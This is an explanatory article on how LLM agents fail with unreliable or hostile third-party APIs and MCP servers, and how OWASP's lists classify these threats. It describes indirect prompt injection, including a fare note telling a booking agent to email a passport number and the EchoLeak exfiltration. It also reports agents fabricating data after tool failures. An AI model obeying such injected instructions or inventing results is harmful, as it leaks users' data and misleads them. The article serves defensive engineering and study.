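# Protecting LLM agents from unreliable and hostile third-party APIs

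## How agents depend on outside services and how those services fail

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Tools let the model do what it cannot do by generating text alone, such as look up today's fares or send an email. Many tools use outside services through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests that programs can send and the replies they can expect. An API is third-party when someone other than the agent's operator runs it and can change it. The operator then depends on software that it cannot inspect or repair. Even if the agent makes sensible choices throughout, one wrong reply can cause it to book the wrong flight.

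*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses travel to distinguish a plain language model, which can only describe a good trip, from an agent, which buys the tickets. Suppose a company's travel-booking agent relies on four outside services: flight search, currency conversion, payment and email. An employee in Berlin asks it for a return flight to Chicago for under €800 and an email confirmation. The flight service quotes prices in dollars, so the agent needs an exchange rate to tell whether a fare is within the limit.

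### The agent loop

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The operator's program does the running, and for the booking agent the work goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the employee's request and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
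2. The model answers with a tool call: the name of the flight-search tool, plus arguments for the two airports and the dates. At this point nothing has happened outside the model.
3. The program reads the arguments, sends the matching request to the flight service and waits for the reply.
4. The program adds the reply to the conversation as a tool result and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
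5. The model writes another tool call, here for the dollar-euro rate, or a final answer. The program repeats the cycle for as long as the model keeps asking for tools.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle and adds that tool definitions go into the system message, the part of the model's input that normally holds the operator's instructions. The tool's result is usually a string, in any format the developer chooses, and the model interprets it "as needed". The model's only information about the flight service therefore comes from the tool's description and the service's replies, and both are in the same input text as the employee's request.

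For some tools, such as web search, the model's provider handles the calls on its own servers, and the model receives the results before the operator's code does. The operator therefore has no obvious place to check them first.

### MCP servers and tool descriptions

Developers can write every connection by hand, or they can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic proposed in November 2024. Hugging Face's *Architectural Components of MCP* divides the system into a host, which is the application that contains the agent; a client, which is the component inside the host that handles the protocol; and a server, which is a program that offers tools. A server may call other APIs, so the booking agent's flight tool can fail because of a bug in the MCP server or an outage at an airline system behind it. The agent may see the same error in both cases.

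Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a client requests a list of tools from a server and receives a name and an input schema for each, usually with a description and sometimes with an output schema for the results. Whoever runs the server writes all of this and can change it later, so text from an outside party reaches the model before the agent calls any tool. The specification requires clients to treat a server's annotations, which describe how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but a client can comply with the protocol without doing so.

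### How an error reaches the model

Most web APIs use HTTP, in which every reply carries a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean that the client seems to have made a mistake, and those in the 500s mean that the server has detected its own failure. The HTTP standard (RFC Editor) defines three of the codes that matter most to agents, and *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added another, 429.

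| Code | Meaning | How the booking agent might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 401 Unauthorized | The request lacks valid credentials | The company's access key for the payment service has expired |
| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request and refuses it | The key allows the agent to look up payments but not to make them |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The client has sent too many requests in a given time | The agent has tried forty combinations of dates in one minute |
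| 503 Service Unavailable | The server is overloaded or down for maintenance, probably for a short time | The flight service is installing an update |

A server that sends 429 (Too Many Requests) or 503 (Service Unavailable) may add a Retry-After header stating how long to wait. Servers don't always send the status code that matches the failure, however. An overloaded server may refuse the connection instead of sending 503, a server under attack may drop connections instead of sending 429, and a server may answer 404 (Not Found) instead of 403 (Forbidden) to hide that a resource exists.

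When an API call fails, the model reads a description of the error rather than handling the status code as a program would. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the operator's program puts a sentence into the tool result, for example that the weather service is unavailable (HTTP 500), and sets a flag that marks it as an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an equivalent flag. MCP's *Errors* advises developers to include a recovery hint in the message, because the model has nothing else to work with. MCP also has protocol errors for malformed requests. The host's software normally deals with these, although the specification allows a client to pass them on to the model.

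### Timing, visibility and persistence

Engineers who study dependability call the cause of a problem a fault and the visible deviation from correct behavior a failure. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to tool calls and divides failures into two classes. In a timing failure, the result arrives too late or never. In a content failure, something arrives but is wrong or unusable: an error message in place of a result, a value of the wrong type, or a well-formed value that is false. For a booking agent, a flight search that hangs for two minutes is a timing failure, and one that returns yesterday's fares is a content failure. Timing failures are especially awkward for payments, because an agent that gets no response can't tell whether the payment service has charged the card.

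Failures also differ in whether the agent gets any sign of trouble. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls a failure loud when the agent receives an explicit error, such as a 503 from the flight service, and quiet when the call seems to succeed and only the content is wrong, such as an old exchange rate returned with status 200. A hanging call becomes loud only if the client has a time limit and reports the timeout to the agent.

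Something as ordinary as a misnamed parameter can cause a quiet failure. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly misnamed filters to public research databases. Many ignored the filter and returned the count for the whole collection with status 200, in one case 691 times too large. Similarly, if the booking agent asked for refundable fares under a parameter name that the flight service did not recognise, it could get back a normal-looking list of all fares. Schema drift, a change in a service's parameters or output format, can therefore cause either loud or quiet failures. If the flight service renames its date parameter, a strict server rejects the old name with an error, while a lenient one ignores it and searches the wrong dates.

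Agents are more likely to notice a fault that produces an explicit error than one that produces a plausible wrong value. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on multi-step tasks, including some in a travel-booking environment, and injected a single fault into most trials. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so they probably caught the wrong value itself in fewer than 58.8% of trials.

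Finally, faults differ in how long they persist. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone fixes it, as when the flight service has retired the address the agent uses. A transient fault clears by itself, as when the currency service restarts and works again ten seconds later. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often in bursts. This could happen if one of the email provider's several machines were broken and only some messages passed through it. Whether retrying can help depends on the fault's persistence, which is rarely clear from a single failed call. Even a 404 code doesn't indicate whether the resource is missing temporarily or permanently.

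### Unstable and hostile services

The failures described so far can all happen without anyone intending harm. An unstable service fails because of overload, bugs, neglect or careless changes. A hostile service is one that someone has built, taken over or altered to misuse the agent. Researchers usually study the two separately; Iannillo and colleagues, for example, exclude attackers from their experiments. An operator has to deal with them together, because the agent often receives identical replies from both.

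Suppose the flight service offers the Chicago ticket for $940 and a dollar is worth €0.90. The fare is then €846, which is over the company's limit. But the currency service returns a rate of 0.84, so the agent calculates a fare of about €790 and buys the ticket. The wrong rate may come from a cache that nobody has refreshed for months, or from an attacker who wants expensive fares to pass the limit. The reply has the same fields, status code and number in both cases, so the agent cannot tell the cause from the reply alone.

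The attacker does not need to control the currency service. HTTP replies often pass through intermediaries such as shared caches, which, according to the HTTP standard, are especially vulnerable to cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false reply stored and served to later clients. An encrypted connection helps the agent verify which server it has reached, but that server's data can still be false. Checking a second source can show that 0.84 is wrong, which is enough reason not to pay, but the operator still won't know from that check whether to wait for the service to recover or cut it off.

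An unreliable service and a hostile one differ more over many calls than in a single call. A stale cache produces errors unrelated to what the agent is doing, so some of them will be harmless. An attacker can choose which value to return, when, and to which customer, and can behave perfectly during testing. Good past performance is therefore much better evidence that a service is stable than that its operator has good intentions.

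### What a model does that ordinary code does not

A conventional booking program follows branches that its developers wrote in advance. It renews the access key after a 401 (unauthorized) error, waits after a 429 (too many requests), and stops and records an error after anything unforeseen. If the rate field contains the word "unavailable", the multiplication fails and the booking stops. The program has no special protection against quiet failures, and it would also multiply by a wrong rate of 0.84. Unlike a model, however, it doesn't interpret the reply and then decide what to do next.

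A model can often correct a failed call itself. If the flight service rejects "Berlin" and asks for an airport code, the model can supply BER and try again, even if no developer foresaw the mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. But the model can also make a bad correction. If the service returns an error because it does not support a filter for refundable fares, the model may drop the condition and book a ticket that the employee cannot cancel.

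The model may also invent the missing data. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In one of their illustrations, a bank-balance query returns the garbled value "#Zx!!" with status "ok", and a fabricated answer gives the balance as $4,182.30. They counted answers that asserted an unsupported value or gave a false reason for withholding one. Under a prompt typical of deployed systems, there were none when the tool reported an error. When it reported success, the rate ranged from 3.5% for truncated replies to 45.3% for values that the tool had replaced with "[REDACTED]". Most of these tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models, so the exact rates may not carry over. The difference between reported errors and reported successes is consistent with Kraishan's results, though,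 and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise traces invented answers to agents that accept faulty data when they first receive it. Sethi and colleagues also read the prompts of nine widely available agent frameworks and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails.

An LLM agent can mistake an error message for content. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent in which a logging bug stored an HTTP 400 error page where news items should have been. The model wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest while every automated test passed. Wu studied only one system, which he runs himself, so the case shows that this failure can happen but not how often. He persuasively blames the software that put the error page there, since the model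 was writing fluently about the text it was given, as it always does.

Finally, the model may obey instructions in the reply. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in data the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. For the booking agent, the notes on a fare might contain a sentence telling it to email the traveller's passport number to a given address "to confirm the seat". The sentence arrives in the same context as the employee's request, and the agent has an email tool. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats the agent as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges, because the agent cannot tell its user's requests from injected ones. The injected text can also sit in a tool description or an error message. The attack can work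 even when the fares are correct, the format is valid and the status is 200, so someone who can edit only an airline's fare notes can reach the agent through a reliable and honestly run flight service.

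## Estimating how often services fail and what it costs a task

To estimate how exposed an agent is, an operator should first list the outside services it depends on and how many times a typical task calls each one. Logs of past tasks give better counts than design documents, because the model decides at run time how many calls to make. The list should also include the systems each service relies on. If a booking agent reaches the airline's system through an MCP server, a search works only when both are running, so two components that each work 99.5% of the time give a search that works about 99% of the time. A model that runs on a provider's servers belongs on the list too, since an agent that makes twenty tool calls one after another calls the model twenty-one times.

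For the booking agent, the tool part of the list might look like this. The success rates are invented.

| Service | Calls per booking | Success rate per call | Bookings in which all its calls succeed | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search | 14 | 99% | 86.9% | The employee gets no flight, or a worse one |
| Currency conversion | 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% | The agent can't check the €800 limit |
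| Payment | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | The agent can't tell whether it has paid |
| Email | 2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | The employee has a ticket and doesn't know it |

The product of the fourth column is about 86%, so roughly one booking in seven has at least one failed call. Flight search causes nearly all of these failures. If its calls succeeded 99.9% of the time, the product would rise to about 98%, whereas making the other three services perfect would only raise it to 87%. A failed payment is much rarer than a failed search but can do more damage, so the operator has to consider the last column as well as the rates.

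### From one call to a whole task

If each call succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, all *n* calls in a task succeed with probability *s*ⁿ. For twenty calls at 99%, that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so almost one task in five has at least one failed call. At 99.9% per call, about 98% of tasks have none.

A retry helps only if the fault has cleared in the meantime. Let *f* be the chance that a call fails the first time and *p* the share of faults that are permanent. After one retry, the chance that the call has still not worked is *f* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). Either the fault was permanent and the retry was bound to fail, or it was transient and the retry ran into a new one. With *f* at 1% and twenty calls per task, the results are:

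| Share of faults that are permanent | Calls still failing after one retry | Tasks in which every call eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| Half | 0.51% | 90.4% |
| Nine in ten | 0.90% | 83.4% |

Without retries, the last column would be 81.8% in every row. Retrying therefore removes almost all failures if faults are transient, but almost none if nine in ten are permanent.

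Real failures aren't independent, though, because a service's failures tend to cluster. An overloaded service that failed a second ago is probably still overloaded, so 99.8% is a best case. Clustering also means that fewer bookings meet a failure. Suppose each of the four services is either up or down for the whole booking, and is up 99% of the time. Then 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of bookings meet no failure, compared with 82% if each call failed independently at the same rate. The other 4% are worse off, however, because every call to the broken service fails. An operator with enough logs can avoid assuming independence by counting how many tasks contained a failed call.

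### Which faults last

Iannillo and colleagues estimated the share of permanent faults from public bug reports. They collected issues and pull requests from 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP servers in September 2025 and, after filtering, used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads. Most of the threads described no failure. The fault profile consists of the 13,824 threads in which GPT-4o could identify both the kind of failure and its persistence. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, with high agreement.

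Permanent faults account for 91.3% of the profile, intermittent ones for 8.0% and transient ones for 0.75%. By kind, 71.2% are explicit errors, 19.1% are content faults that raise no error, and 9.7% are delays or calls that never return. If an agent met faults in these proportions, its case would be close to the bottom row of the table, and retrying would be nearly useless.

A running agent probably meets a different mix of faults. People rarely open a GitHub issue about a timeout that cleared in ten seconds, but they are more likely to if they can't get a server to work at all. Quiet faults may also be under-represented because users can't report what they haven't noticed. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that bug reports over-represent lasting, reproducible faults, and therefore call their distribution a stress profile. The profile also contains no failure rate, because a thread may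 represent one failed call or a million, and nobody counted the calls that worked. It thus gives an operator a rough upper estimate of *p* but no estimate of *f*.

### How often services are unavailable

The best measurements of availability cover public MCP servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 remote servers listed on Smithery, a large hosting platform, once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The main errors were 400 (Bad Request) and 500 (Internal Server Error), which Liu and colleagues attribute to updates that broke compatibility. Since a 400 code indicates a problem with the client's request, some of these servers may still have worked for clients that sent what the new version expected.

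Servers that researchers find by scanning the internet disappear much faster than the Smithery servers. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security survey, 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) were unreachable about three days after an earlier scan had confirmed them. Many of these seem to have been short-lived deployments on shared hosting, which would explain the difference. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled Smithery and the official MCP registry and also found listed addresses that returned only timeouts or errors, apparently because nobody maintained the servers behind them.

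The surveys are better evidence of how likely an arbitrary listed server is to work at all and to be there next quarter. They don't give the chance that a call to a well-run payment service will fail, because they count an abandoned hobby server as down every week, and a company that picks its suppliers with any care won't be using it. To estimate *f*, an operator needs telemetry, meaning automatic records of the agent's own calls. Each record should contain the service and tool, the time, the response time, the status code or error flag, and whether any retry worked and after how long. The retry data replaces the guess about *p*. If 1% of calls fail and 70% of failed calls succeed on the second attempt, 0.3% of calls remain broken and about 94% of twenty-call tasks succeed.

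High reliability takes many calls to establish. After *n* calls without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so confirming 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 calls without a failure. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, an agent using a Claude Sonnet model had four observed failures in 1,170 calls. If those calls were independent, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and the share of twenty-call tasks without a failure could be anywhere from 84% to 98%. An operator with a few dozen bookings a week will need months of logs for a useful estimate, and should assume a failure rate near the high end of the range until then.

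Telemetry of this kind misses quiet failures, and a high success rate per call doesn't guarantee good results. The Sonnet agent's calls went through 99.66% of the time, but it passed a far smaller share of its tasks. Estimating the rate of quiet failures requires checking a sample of the successful replies against another source.

### What a failure does to the result

Iannillo and colleagues used their fault profile in an experiment with MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It can replace a reply with an error, alter some of its words, change its data type, delay it for 30 seconds or never deliver it. They ran 25 tasks, three times each, with two open-weight models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) in three agent frameworks. They repeated all of this without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector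 adding faults. That made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

The average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 when the injector passed replies through to 3.23 when it added faults. Over 90% of the runs with faults still finished, and among runs that finished under both conditions the score fell 57%. So the agents mostly handed in poor answers, which are harder for an operator to spot than crashes or timeouts.

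The size of the drop depends on how the experiment injected faults. The injector chose a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault hit every later call to every tool, so most runs never had a working tool. For the booking agent, this would be like losing flight search, currency conversion, payment and email at once. The 60% is therefore little help in estimating what happens when only one of the four is down. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent, so the experiment also provides almost no evidence about faults that a retry could fix.

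How far an agent's score fell depended on whether the model could do the task without the tool. In one run the larger model converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Four tasks that needed real-time data, such as weather and maps, kept a median of only 6% of their fault-free score, and a booking agent depends on its tools in the same way because it needs today's fares. The grading also penalised honesty, giving zero on every measure to an agent that told the user it couldn't reach the map tool and offered to try another approach. For a real booking, that response would be much better than an invented fare.

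The larger model was no more resilient than the smaller one. Under faults, both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores (p = 0.96), and the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs, against 95.6% for the smaller. This is weak evidence against scale, because the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either model, both come from one family, and both are well behind the best current models. Also, when every tool is broken, a better model can do little except report the failure, which earned no credit here. The choice of framework seemed to matter somewhat more, and agents built on LangChain lost the least. But the frameworks also made different numbers of calls and so encountered different numbers of faults, and Iannillo and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive.

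They also read the larger model's reasoning in one framework and found no case in which it recognized a fault as permanent. The model usually guessed that its parameters were wrong and tried a variation or another tool. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run it retried twelve times. A permanent fault can thus waste time and tokens as well as cause the agent to miss the answer.

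### Evidence from live services

Agents do much better when errors are isolated and the service is otherwise working. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents that sent commands to the API of ServiceNow, a platform for running business processes. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of API errors, which suggests that agents usually recovered from failed calls and that tasks failed for other reasons. The 82% from the compounding calculation is the share of tasks that encounter no errors. The success rate may be higher, because agents can recover from errors, or lower, because they also make mistakes when every call works.

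*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of those causes. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, and the servers return real rate limits, version mismatches and transient errors. Almost every task needs at least two servers. An agent passes if its final answer covers at least 75% of the facts that experts listed in advance. Across 20 models, 63.3% of failures were errors of understanding or reasoning, such as stopping too early or combining the results wrongly. The other 36.7% involved tools, but most of these were the agent's own mistakes, such as picking the wrong tool or calling none. Failure to recover from an error was the main cause of 10.3% of failures, which works out at roughly 3.6% of all runs. For Muse Spark, the Meta model that scored highest in the paper, it was about 2%.

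Scores have risen since. In late October 2026, the pass rates on Scale AI's MCP-Atlas leaderboard were 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5. The margins of error are about two points each, so the order of the three is uncertain. Even these agents fail more than one task in ten, and the services they use are probably more dependable than most, because Bandi and colleagues chose servers partly for their stability and fixed their versions. The test software has also retried transient tool errors since April 2026. An operator who uses less carefully chosen services, or doesn't retry such errors, should expect more failures from the same model.

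Agents can also become less accurate when a service changes but keeps working. Liu and colleagues examined 515 MCP servers with a published version history and found that 54.6% of the original tools had been changed or withdrawn by the latest version. To measure the effect, they had an AI model make realistic updates to 123 servers, with instructions to keep existing functions working, and gave agents the same 201 tasks before and after. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77, so models with similar initial scores can differ considerably in how well they handle change. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

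The agents read the new tool descriptions at the start of each task, so outdated knowledge of the tools can't explain the drop. Adding tools and rewording descriptions did the most harm, while removing them made little difference. In one task an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server it searched by city, got all the trains and received full marks. An update added a note to one parameter that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between a single pair of stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell to 5, although a log of failed calls would have contained nothing unusual.

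## Classifying the threats with OWASP's lists

An operator's logs cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. To prepare for others, the operator needs a list of what can go wrong. The usual starting point is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Its GenAI Security Project, an open-source initiative and expert community (OWASP, 2025), covers generative AI, including agents. Several OWASP lists apply to outside services, and they overlap, so one event can fall under three or four codes.

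### How the lists fit together

*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* is the most detailed of these lists. Version 1.1, which OWASP released in December 2025, describes seventeen threats, numbered T1 to T17. Readers find the relevant ones by answering six questions about their agent, such as whether it relies on stored memory and whether it acts through tools or outside integrations. The guide covers only what agents add to existing risks, and refers readers to OWASP's other lists for ordinary weaknesses in web applications, APIs and language models.

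The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list for setting priorities. It appeared on 9 December 2025, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with helping to develop it. Its codes, ASI01 to ASI10, are named after the Agentic Security Initiative, which produced both lists. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), explains that version 1.1 of the T list was a minor update to align it with the new Top 10. The two lists still don't match one to one. For example, a malicious MCP server could come under T16, T17 or ASI04.

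The older Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any software built on a language model. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information kept the first two places in the 2026 edition. Excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) rose from sixth to third, and supply chain risks fell to fourth. *Threats and Mitigations* still uses the 2025 numbering, in which supply chain is LLM03 and excessive agency is LLM06. Anyone who copies these codes into a risk register should include the year.

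OWASP wrote the API Security Top 10 mainly for organisations that offer APIs, but the last entry in the 2023 edition, Unsafe Consumption of APIs (API10:2023), is about those that call them. Developers tend to trust data from a well-known company more than data from their own users, so they check it less. A program has this weakness if, for example, it accepts replies over an unencrypted connection, uses them without validation, follows redirects blindly, or sets no timeout and no limit on the resources it spends on a reply. The main remedies are to assess a provider's security before using its API, encrypt all traffic, validate every reply and keep a list of permitted redirect targets. All of this applies to the program that runs the booking agent, but the entry is about data that code will process, so it offers little protection against instructions in a well-formed fare note that a model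 may obey.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the T list to systems in which several agents coordinate. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares the guide's threats with research on such systems and finds gaps, many of which involve no attacker. According to the paper, the guide covers deliberate manipulation of an agent's goals but omits the harmless-looking drift when each agent passes on a slightly different version of the task. The guide also treats hallucinations as isolated events, although one agent's false output can spread to others. None of the paper's proposed additions covers an outage or a changed format at an outside service, but the paper does recommend testing whether multi-agent systems can withstand injected delays and corrupted messages.

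In November 2026 OWASP also published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. Most of the controls described below date from December 2025, so an operator should compare them with the newer guide before making them requirements.

The lists are based on expert judgement and reported incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten ASI entries, but not for the other four, which include cascading failures (ASI08). The T entries include attack scenarios but no frequencies. An operator can use them to check that nothing is missing from a register, but has to estimate the likelihood of each entry some other way.

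### Manipulation through replies and tool descriptions

In tool misuse (T2), an attacker uses deceptive input to make an agent abuse tools it has permission to use. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call to reserve 500 seats instead of one. T2 includes agent hijacking, in which the agent reads data that an attacker has manipulated and then takes unintended actions, so a reply from the flight service can start the attack. Permissions alone won't stop it, because the agent is authorized to make the calls. OWASP recommends checking calls before they run, limiting how often the agent can use each tool, setting clear operational boundaries and logging calls to spot unusual patterns. For financial tools, it also recommends requiring the user's explicit approval.

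Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) covers many of the same threats but does not always need an attacker. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining and ambiguous instructions as causes, alongside manipulated tool outputs. ASI02 could therefore include an agent booking a non-refundable fare because the employee's request was vague. The recommended controls include a profile for each tool that sets its permissions, maximum call rate and allowed destinations for data.

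In agent goal hijack (ASI01), the attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by the co-lead of the Top 10, gives an example based on EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the assistant sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Sotiropoulos's recommendations for the whole list include screening input for instructions, cryptographically signing the agent's goals, restricting its tools and requiring approval for individual actions.

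A fare note that tells the booking agent to email the traveller's passport number comes under both ASI01, because the note gives the agent a new goal, and ASI02, because the agent misuses its email tool. For ASI01, screening might remove the instruction before the model reads it. If that fails, for ASI02, a tool profile that lets the agent send email only to company addresses would keep the passport number inside the company.

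T16, insecure inter-agent protocol abuse, covers an agent's connection to its tools through MCP as well as communication between agents. In OWASP's response-injection scenario, an attacker intercepts or crafts a server's reply so that it contains malicious context or tool metadata. The agent treats this content as trusted protocol data and performs unintended operations. In another scenario, the attacker puts a misleading tool description in a shared registry, and an agent calls the tool under false assumptions.

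OWASP's controls for T16 include strong authentication, encryption, logging, tight limits on delegation between agents, and validation of all protocol data, including tool metadata. Encryption and authentication don't help against a hostile server, so the operator has to rely mainly on validation and on limits to what the agent can do.

### Compromised components

Supply chain compromise (T17) occurs when a malicious, vulnerable or outdated component, such as a model, software library or tool, becomes part of the agent and lets an attacker steer it, take data or run code. The corresponding entry in the Top 10 is agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04). Its definition, as quoted in the newsletter Angles of Attack, covers agents, tools and related artefacts from third parties. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a course from the software security company Snyk, also includes tool definitions,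 agent registries and update channels. An agent may reload some of these each time it runs, so a review at installation doesn't cover later versions.

For T17, OWASP recommends digital signatures, version control with peer review, restrictions on untrusted tools, sandboxing and continuous monitoring for drift. It also recommends a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of every component. For ASI04, Sotiropoulos adds pinned versions, so the agent keeps using the exact version someone approved until someone approves another.

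A signature shows who published a component and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may have signed something harmful. In the Amazon Q incident, which OWASP uses as a scenario, an attacker got a destructive prompt into the public code repository of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon unknowingly published it in an official update, though the prompt failed to run as intended. A signature from Amazon would have been genuine, so peer review of prompts was the more relevant control. Signatures and pinning also can't prevent changes inside a remote service. The operator can pin the flight-search tool's description, but the company that runs the tool can still change its prices, fare notes or code at any time.

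### Overload, false information and spread

In resource overload (T4), an attacker deliberately exhausts an agent's computing power, its memory or the outside services it depends on. In OWASP's scenario of API quota depletion, the attacker floods the agent with requests that each trigger a call to an outside API. The calls use up the operator's quota, block legitimate users and raise the bill. The outside service is not at fault here, and its 429 (Too Many Requests) errors are a symptom of the attack. The definition also covers a hostile service that keeps an agent busy, although the closest scenario is about inputs crafted to take a lot of computation to analyse. The controls are quotas, rate limits for each agent session, load monitoring and automatic suspension of any process that exceeds its limit. OWASP also recommends tracking the combined consumption of all agents, because several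 agents can overload a system while each stays within its own limit.

Cascading hallucination attacks (T5) exploit a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, which then spread through memory, tools or other agents. In one scenario, similar to the travel example, an attacker injects false exchange rates, and agents lose money by negotiating transactions at unrealistic values. "Hallucination" is a poor name for this, because the false rates come from the attacker rather than the model. OWASP's recommended controls still suit both invented and injected falsehoods: validating outputs, consulting several sources, checking information a second time before critical decisions, recording where each piece of knowledge came from and limiting the spread of unverified claims.

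The cascading failures entry (ASI08) most clearly covers accidents as well as attacks. In the release-candidate wording that Sotiropoulos presented, "a single fault or malicious event" spreads across interlinked agents and does increasing harm. His example is a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone injected an alert. Other agents accept the alarm and shut down systems that were never in danger. According to Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, the initial fault can have any origin, including a corrupted tool response. A problem that stays within one agent belongs under another entry.

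The controls for ASI08 also allow for accidents, and most of them are standard practice in reliability engineering. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* works through OWASP's guidelines for an agent he built to answer questions about his health data. The first is to design for times when the language model, the agent's own components or external sources are unavailable. Others are to isolate components, issue short-lived credentials for each task, have a separate policy engine check planned actions, put checkpoints or human review before high-risk outputs, and slow or pause the system when something unusual spreads quickly. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* adds quotas, circuit breakers and tests that replay earlier events.

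### Seven events from the travel example

The table classifies seven events that the booking agent might encounter, first as if someone caused them deliberately and then as if nobody meant any harm. The last column describes each event in terms from dependability engineering.

| Event | Someone meant harm | Nobody meant harm | Dependability description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight service returns 429 errors for an hour | T4 | No T entry; ASI08 if the trouble spreads | Loud and transient; the agent's own call rate may be the cause |
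| The flight service renames its price field | T17 at most | No T entry | Permanent until someone updates the client; loud or quiet |
| The service returns yesterday's price | T2, as agent hijacking | No T entry | Quiet content failure |
| A tool description changes after approval | ASI04, T17; T16 if it misleads the agent | No clear entry | Permanent change; no failure if the new text is accurate and the agent still works |
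| A reply contains instructions | ASI01, T2; T16 if they pose as protocol data | No clear entry | Poor fit, since the fares may be correct and on time |
| Every reply asks for another call | T4 | No T entry; ASI08 if other agents suffer | Each reply may look correct, but the series never ends |
| Five agents read one false exchange rate | T5, ASI08 | ASI08 | Quiet content failure with a common cause |

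The second column is full and the third is mostly empty, even though the innocent version of several of these events is probably more common. A service may send 429 errors because the company chose too small a plan, and a renamed field is nearly always an ordinary update. Endless requests for another call can come from a bug in pagination, which delivers long results a page at a time. If the link to the next page leads back to the current one, an agent that follows it will keep fetching the same page until something stops it.

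Even a reply that contains instructions can be innocent. An airline might write "call us to reconfirm your seat" for human passengers, and an agent with a telephone tool might try to make the call. A tool's owner may also reword its description in good faith and still make agents worse at using it, as Liu and colleagues found with updated MCP servers. A control that alerts the operator to any change in a description works whether the change is malicious or innocent, but the ASI04 definition covers only malicious changes.

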